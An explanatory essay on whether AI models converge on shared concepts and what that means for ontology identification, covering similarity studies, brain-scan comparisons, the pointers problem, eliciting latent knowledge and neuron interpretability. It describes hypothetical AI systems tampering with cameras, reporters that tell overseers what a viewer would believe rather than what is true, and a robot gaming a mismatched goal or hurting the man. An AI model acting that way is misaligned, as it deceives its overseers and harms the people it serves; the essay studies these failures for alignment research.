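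Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more alike on questions that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. The overall result is the opposite of what we would expect if models grow alike by getting reality right. The CKA was uncalibrated and each group had only about 200 questions, which risks the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, but neighbour overlap showed the same difference (0.645 against 0.584).

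Usama and Chang also trained probes on one model to predict whether its answer would be right, and applied them to the other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers. The information about correctness that the models shared was therefore only weakly decodable and had little effect on their answers.

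### What else produces agreement

Agreement among models is good evidence for a single ontology only if they would be unlikely to agree without one. Suppose models that share data and architecture have a 90% chance of agreeing if the world has one best set of categories, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Their agreement would then raise the odds of a single best set by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If models with nothing in common had an 80% chance of agreeing if there is one best set and a 10% chance if there isn't, their agreement would raise the odds eightfold. These numbers are made up, but current models are much closer to the first example than the second.

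Shared architecture alone can produce high similarity scores. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between networks with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained networks. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks. Those networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their design and from receiving the same questions.

Shared data probably contributes as well. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that text models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They attribute the agreement to a real signal, the attributes each object has, and the difference to noise that shrinks as a model sees more examples. In support, they split models' activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and found that these features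 often matched better between vision and language models than the original activity did. But people also use common words in similar ways across many texts, so the effect of word frequency doesn't show whether the agreement comes from a shared reality or from shared habits of writing. Either way, models agree least about rare things, where the boundaries of categories are most likely to be in doubt.

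Human labels also affect how much models agree. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns from captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. Even a model trained on unlabelled photographs learns from people's choices about what to show, such as a whole mug rather than half a mug and some table. Huh and colleagues add that human-like designs may have survived because AI researchers often try to build systems that think like people.

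Human data can pass human categories on to a model, so for someone who wants a model to share those categories, it may not matter that the agreement comes from such data. But agreement among models trained on photographs and web pages gives little reason to expect the same categories in a system trained on radar signals, or in one that learns mainly from its own experiments.

Models can also agree with one another while differing from people. All three sizes of V-JEPA 2 lost track of a hidden moving ball when its surroundings stayed visible, which hardly any adult would do. Koepke and colleagues found a similar difference between vision and language models. Six language models ranked similarities within categories almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Across categories, vision and language models agreed on the full ranking of similarities only 51% to 58% as well as vision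 models agreed among themselves. Longer captions improved this agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference.

Similarity scores also don't settle what a pattern of activity represents. If a pattern appears for cats and, in poor light, for small dogs, it could represent "cat" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "cat, or small dog in poor light". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of the kind used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it, because two models could have the same pattern under either reading. It suggests studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

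### Do better models predict brains better?

Researchers can use brain scans to compare models with people directly. In a typical study, people listen to a story in a scanner, and a language model processes the same words. Researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the brain's responses from the model's activity, and measure how well the predictions correlate with the real responses. If capable models and brains are both approaching one representation of reality, better models should give better predictions.

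*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies from 2023 to 2025. Antonello and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling in size added about the same amount. Two other groups also found that larger models did better. But a larger model gives the linear formula more numbers to work with, regardless of what the model has learned. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

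Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, predicted brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions. Getting better at predicting text beyond that point did not improve these predictions. Learning to predict text seems to make a model more brain-like at first, but the evidence that this continues in stronger models is mixed. López-Cardona and colleagues read the studies as supporting the Platonic hypothesis overall, but accept that neither size nor skill at prediction fully explains the match between models and brains.

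Most of the models in these studies process language, so the results provide little evidence about video predictors. The linear formula also works much like a probe, so a good fit doesn't show that the model and the brain group things the same way.

### A more decisive comparison

Stronger evidence would come from learners that differ in their data, senses and bodies. Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, made of echoes for a bat and warmth for a tick. One network might learn from a robot hand squeezing and lifting things, another from sonar, and another from video with no people in it. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has not yet shown the convergence seen in vision and language, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the data.

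Some evidence suggests that different senses can lead to compatible concepts of shape. Huh and colleagues cite a study in which children who were born blind and later gained their sight quickly learned to match shapes they saw with shapes they knew by touch. But these children all had human brains and bodies, so the study can't show what a very different learner would do.

The comparison would also have to focus on boundaries. Suppose researchers ask two learners whether pairs of points belong to the same object, using 950 ordinary pairs and 50 doubtful ones, such as a point on a mug and a point on its moving shadow. If the learners agree on every ordinary pair and half of the doubtful ones, their overall agreement is 97.5%. Researchers would need to score the doubtful pairs separately to see that agreement on them is no better than chance.

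People would need to answer the same questions, so that researchers could separate the cases where people agree from those where they don't. Untrained networks with the same designs would show how much agreement comes from architecture alone. The readouts should also build in as little of the human concept as possible. If the robot hand and the sonar network both counted a cup and saucer as two objects while someone was drinking and as one on the way to the table, as people do, shared photographs and captions could not explain the agreement.

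## What follows for ontology identification?

Suppose a man asks a robot to make sure he doesn't lose a coin, then closes his hand over it. The robot chooses its actions by predicting what its camera will show, but the camera shows only a fist. The robot's goal depends on whether the coin is still inside. To give the robot this goal, its designers have to find whatever in the predictor's internal activity corresponds to the coin being in the hand, or establish that nothing does. Researchers began studying this problem with imaginary agents, well before video predictors were good enough to raise it in practice.

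### Goals whose terms disappear

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, and the goal has no meaning until the agent translates it. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which don't change with the model. But then the robot guarding the man's coin could meet its goal by keeping his fist looking the same, even if the coin were gone.

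De Blanc proposed to translate the goal by matching the structure of the two models. Let φ turn each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, and let ψ do the reverse. T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' predictions of how an action x changes the state, and A₀ and A₁ are their predictions of what the agent will sense. A good translation makes

T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

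and the same in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other.

In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then learns that there are five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best translation the program found matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the third of the five locations about equally between the two middle locations of the four. The goal therefore carried over intact. If the goal had been the third of the four locations, the same translation would have given full value to the fourth of the five and about half value to the third.

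The ends of the corridor translate cleanly because the agent can sense them directly. The coin in the fist is more like the middle, since only later events, such as the hand opening, connect it to anything the camera shows. De Blanc also described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, develops the "make diamonds" example. It defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and gives a program with unlimited computing power the task of making it. The program's designers might not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they did, they might not know how the program represents it.

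Programmers could restrict the program to considering only universes made of indivisible atoms, where counting diamonds is easy. But when quantum experiments contradict classical physics, the simplest explanation the program can still consider is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating the results. The program would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer, with unpredictable effects on ours. Arbital predicts that less exotic changes will cause trouble much sooner, for instance when a system finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

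A commenter on the page objects that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand, which nobody would do for a real system. A system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same learning process to work out what the word means after its model of physics changes. This is a good reason not to start from hand-written definitions, but designers would still have to check what the system had learned.

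### Wanting the coin itself

Wentworth's argument in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. For example, a man may value having a coin, not just believing that he has it. If a conjuror secretly swaps the coin for a metal washer, the man has lost something even if he never finds out. But "the coin" is also a variable in his model of the world, and such models can be wrong. Someone might sincerely want ghosts to be happy, for instance. An AI that adopts a person's model also adopts its mistakes, while a better model may contain nothing that matches the person's goal. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model.

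Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. If an AI shows them pictures of possible futures, it may learn to favour futures in which atrocities stay out of the news. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the effects themselves. Their behaviour doesn't reveal everything they value either, because they may care about strangers their choices will never affect.

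Wentworth does think many human concepts refer to something. Trees, for example, form a repeated pattern, and examining one provides information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice them. *The Pointers Problem* thus leads to the question that natural latents are meant to answer.

### Two ways to answer a question about the coin

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) recast the problem as one about training. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by searching for actions after which a predictor network forecasts that the camera will show the diamond in place. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast the picture correctly, so they propose training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activity and answer questions about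 what is really happening.

People can train a reporter only on questions that they can answer themselves. For the coin, they might use slow, well-lit clips and hope that the reporter goes on to answer correctly about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe. The table adds a cruder detector that responds to any clip in which a coin has appeared, and assumes that the predictor itself keeps track of the coin:

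| Clip | Coin in the closed hand? | Direct translator | Human simulator | "A coin appeared" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand closes over a coin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No coin at any point | No | No | No | No |
| Somebody visibly takes the coin before the hand closes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Conjuror slips the coin up a sleeve unseen | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training clips are all like the first two rows, the crude detector, the translator and the simulator all answer perfectly. The crude detector gets clips like the third row wrong. The translator and the simulator would give different answers on clips like the last row, but viewers would label those clips wrongly. Suppose viewers label 1,000 clips and a trick fools them in 10. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator. If no trick fools the viewers, the two do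 equally well.

Conjurors know where the coin went in their own tricks, so they could label them. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a viewer who checks for every trick conjurors know, and it would miss a trick based on physics no person understands. AI assistants might extend what people understand, but Christiano and colleagues expect that training could sometimes find useful patterns with fewer resources than people and their assistants would need to understand them. They also consider having people adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model might not contain variables for coins or hands.

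They then look for penalties that would favour the translator even when both reporters fit the data. Penalizing program length seems promising, because the simulator has to include a whole model of a human viewer, while the translator only has to locate the coin. But if the predictor represents the scene as a huge number of tiny parts, finding the coin among them might take a longer program than imitating the viewer.

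*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes penalizing computing time as more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. It also suggests penalizing reporters that wait for the finished video, which the simulator normally needs. This second penalty fails if a thief first makes sure that nobody could notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal. The simulator could then say that the coin is safe without waiting for the finished video, because it could already tell that a viewer would think so.

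Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can construct any plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that an ordinary probe would usually fail. They also restrict the problem to clear questions with clear answers. In the coin case, the danger depends on whether and how the model represents the hand's contents.

### If the forecasts depend on the coin

In the most favourable case, the coin's presence can be decoded from the model's activity, and the model uses it to make forecasts. Designers would look for the activity that represents the coin. To test whether it affects the forecasts, they would copy it from a run on a clip with a coin into a run on a clip with an empty fist. The model should then predict that the hand will open to reveal a coin. If it does, designers could define the robot's goal in terms of that activity.

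A probe trained on easy clips would be right about most ordinary hands. It could fail on a conjuring trick if it had learned to detect what viewers would believe. This is more likely in a model trained on text, because language models can represent each character's beliefs separately. A model trained only on video may have no representation of viewers' beliefs for a simple probe to find. Designers could test the probe on animated tricks, since the program that draws the scene records where the coin is. If the coin is up the sleeve, the model should also predict that it will fall out when the man lowers his arm.

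### If the forecasts leave the coin out

In the experiments with boxes, V-JEPA 2's encoder kept information about a hidden ball that its predictor mostly failed to use. Suppose the robot's model treats coins in hands the same way. A probe on the encoder would correctly indicate that the hand contains a coin, perhaps even in difficult clips. But the robot plans with the predictor's forecasts, which show an empty hand opening. It could ask the man to wave to somebody while he is standing over a drain, because the forecast doesn't show the coin falling. Designers who monitored only the probe would not notice the problem.

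Christiano and colleagues are most confident that a model knows something when it correctly predicts the consequences. By that standard, this model doesn't know the coin is there, although it contains the information. *two challenges for elk*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out more generally that it is hard to distinguish a model's beliefs from its other representations. For instance, a language model that reads a novel may represent claims that it doesn't use to answer questions about the real world.

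Designers would therefore have to make the planner use the information as well as find it, either by giving it the probe's output or by retraining the predictor, as Xie and Alanwar did with boxes. Retraining is probably safer, because a planner that relies on the probe may choose actions for which the probe is wrong.

### If the model draws the line elsewhere

The model might instead have a category such as "small metal disc inside a fist". Its forecasts could depend on this category and be right about nearly every hand in its training videos. But the category would include the conjuror's washer and might exclude a coin tucked between two fingers.

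The two categories agree on easy clips, so a probe trained on those clips would get a perfect score, and adding more of them wouldn't reveal the difference. Even if a test included the difficult cases in their natural proportions, 100 clips would miss a difference that affects one clip in 1,000 about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

To identify the concept, designers would have to look for cases where plausible versions of it disagree and ask someone which version is right. The man could reject the washer immediately. He may never have thought about whether a coin between his fingers is "in" his hand, but he would probably say it counts, since he only wants not to lose it. The diamond-making program has a similar problem when it learns that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons. These atoms form the same bonds as the others, and the original goal doesn't determine whether they count.

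### If there is no coin to find

A probe can appear to work even if the model has no representation of what is in the hand. It might learn to respond to a tight fist, or to a trace of the coin from earlier in the clip. With the easy clips in the first two rows of the table, that trace is enough for a perfect score. But the probe would still indicate a coin in the hand when someone had just taken it out.

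Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, and even methods that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For the coin, one alternative is that the probe did all the learning itself, so designers should train the same probe on an untrained network with the same architecture.

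The designers' next step depends on what the model lacks. If it has no variable for the contents of a hand but records what is at each point in space, a short program could check the points inside the fist for a coin. Christiano and colleagues imagine working out in much the same way whether a diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. If the model has no information about the coin, no translation can supply it, and the designers have to train the model further.

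Xie and Alanwar tried such training on first-person video of real hands. They edited the video so that a coin stayed in the palm as the hand closed, disappeared 0.8 seconds earlier or never appeared. They trained the encoder and predictor for 8,000 steps, and these clips made up about a third of each batch. The model then distinguished the three situations in new clips, including clips of two people whose hands were not in the training data.

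### What single neurons carry

These four cases would be easier to tell apart if designers could read a network directly instead of training probes. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector to the model's activity, scaled by a factor that depends on the input. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an early image classifier that responded to both cats and cars.

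*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread much of this evidence. According to Newsroom America (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. They estimated that about 90% of the halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, and they did not yet understand another 2–4%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on where one sets the threshold for "one thing".

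Other results support parts of this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons divide up a model's computation as sparsely as the learned features that many researchers use instead. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

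A neuron with one clear job may still not correspond to one thing in the world. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" for both the Gospel writer John and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its job is always the same, but it concerns a name rather than a person. Cammarata describes neurons whose categories expand during training to include related things. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later the phrase "do it yourself". So a neuron can have a clear main job even if a person would draw the boundaries of its category differently. Separate neurons for coins and fists also wouldn't be enough to show whether a coin is inside a fist or next to it.

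The number of neurons involved is another obstacle. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same sort of sparsity test to 23 models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep active per token to limit the rise in its prediction loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This study did not test the 90% estimate.

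Newsroom America also reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. These objections could both be right even if a high share of neurons are readable, because knowing what each part does is not enough to know how hundreds of thousands of parts together produce an answer. The neuron results make it more plausible that designers can find candidates for a concept like "coin", but they don't show which candidate has the right boundaries.

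### Is a pointer enough?

Some optimists think convergence would make much of alignment easy. If a predictor already contains the things people care about as natural categories, nobody has to define them, and designers only have to point to the right ones. Suppose the model has a million categories and one matches the man's exactly. Twenty yes-or-no answers could single it out if each eliminated half of the remaining candidates, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. If his category could instead include any combination of 100 kinds of situation, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and he would need to answer for all 100 kinds.

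Convergence would also reduce the length penalty that Christiano and colleagues discuss, because the direct translator can be shorter when the predictor's categories more closely resemble human ones. This is probably the strongest reason to think a shared ontology helps alignment.

However, a predictor trained on human data may represent what people believe just as naturally as it represents coins. The human simulator then becomes shorter too. Twenty answers can't distinguish "the coin is in the hand" from "a viewer would think so" if the two agree in all twenty cases. Designers still need correctly labeled examples in which the two differ.

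A shared concept also doesn't give a system the corresponding goal. A pickpocket and a coin's owner may have the same concept of the coin in the owner's closed hand but want different things to happen to it. Optimists can accept this, because on their view designers supply the goal when they use the pointer. But the pointer has to be connected to whatever chooses the system's actions, and with the right sign, so that the system pursues the goal rather than its opposite. The system's ability to predict people doesn't guarantee either condition.

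Small differences between concepts become more serious when a system searches hard for the best plan. Suppose the model's category and the man's disagree about one plan in 1,000. If the robot considers 10 plans, it has about a 1% chance of coming across such a plan. If it considers 10,000, it will almost certainly find one. The robot will choose that plan if it scores highest, which may well happen because the wrong category can be easier to satisfy. For example, gluing a washer into the man's palm would keep a "small metal disc inside a fist" extremely secure.

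One reply is that a system capable of finding this plan could also predict that the man would object, and could ask him first. Arbital likewise recommends that an AI ask its programmers about ambiguous cases instead of acting on a mixture of interpretations, but adds that the AI then has to identify its programmers, which could raise the same problem again. Identifying them may not be difficult in practice for a system that recognises people well. It matters more that the system is designed to ask, and that the man understands the plan he is approving. For a coin in a hand, a pointer combined with such questions might well be enough, provided the forecasts depend on the coin.

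### Persons, harm and consent

The goal of keeping the coin safe is subject to other goals that the man didn't mention. The robot should not break his fingers to check on the coin, for example, or take his hand away from him. These goals require the concepts of person, harm and consent, which involve more than the motion of objects and the pursuit of goals.

Deciding who counts as a person is partly a question of values. Arbital compares the status of chimpanzees to the status of heavier carbon atoms. Scientists can describe chimpanzees' brains and abilities in detail, but people may still disagree about how much to care about them. A model that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would have to include or exclude chimpanzees, and prediction alone can't show which choice is right.

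Whether an event is harmful depends on what would have happened otherwise, which a camera can't record. A nurse's needle, for example, hurts a child but may prevent a disease. Text contains many judgements of this kind, and researchers can access some of what models learn from them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without using labelled examples and tested how well they detected harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. But detecting harmful text is different from detecting harm, since "Leave the pan where it is" contains nothing alarming even if the pan is about to fall on someone.

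Consent depends on what people know and how free they are to refuse. Suppose a film shows the man opening his hand and a stranger taking the coin. He may be giving it away, helping with a magic trick or obeying a threat made before the film began. The visible movements could be identical in all three cases. Distinguishing them improves a video predictor's predictions only if something later in the film differs, for example if the man calls the police. Text provides more evidence, because writers often mention the threat.

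### Drives that a predictor lacks

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that human values depend on innate drives as well as learned concepts. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which builds its model of the world almost from scratch, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes largely specify. The steering part supplies hunger, pain and the basis of social instincts, and makes some learned concepts matter to the person. In these terms, a predictor has something like the learning part without the drives, so it might learn to recognise embarrassment perfectly without any tendency to prevent it.

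Evolution had to solve a version of ontology identification, because genes can't specify in advance which nerve cells will come to represent a friend in pain. Byrnes treats how the brain links feelings to those cells as an open question. The simple detectors that make newborns turn towards faces may be part of the answer. Arbital describes a case where the link fails. Some people are distressed by the idea that human beings are only atoms, perhaps because their feelings respond to the brain's usual representation of people and not to a collection of atoms.

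Drives may also determine which things a learner groups together. A stubbed toe, an insult and a broken promise look nothing alike on video, and people may group them as harms partly because all three feel bad. If so, a learner without those feelings is less likely to form the category from video, even if it predicts each event well.

One reply, based on the inheritance argument, is that a text predictor can learn the category without having these feelings, because people who do have them have written about all three events using words such as "hurt". A doctor who has never had a migraine can likewise learn to recognise one from patients' descriptions. This reply is convincing for familiar harms but weaker for new kinds of case, where people would consult their own reactions and a model has only their past descriptions.

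A text predictor can also imitate some of the behaviour that drives cause. If it continues the words of a considerate person, it will usually write considerate things. Byrnes's argument applies mainly to AI that learns and pursues goals in the way a brain does, so it may have less force for a model that imitates people. But the robot with the coin uses its forecasts to find actions that serve the goal its designers gave it, not to imitate anyone. It might correctly predict that the man will cry out if it forces his fingers open, and still force them open, because its goal concerns only the coin.
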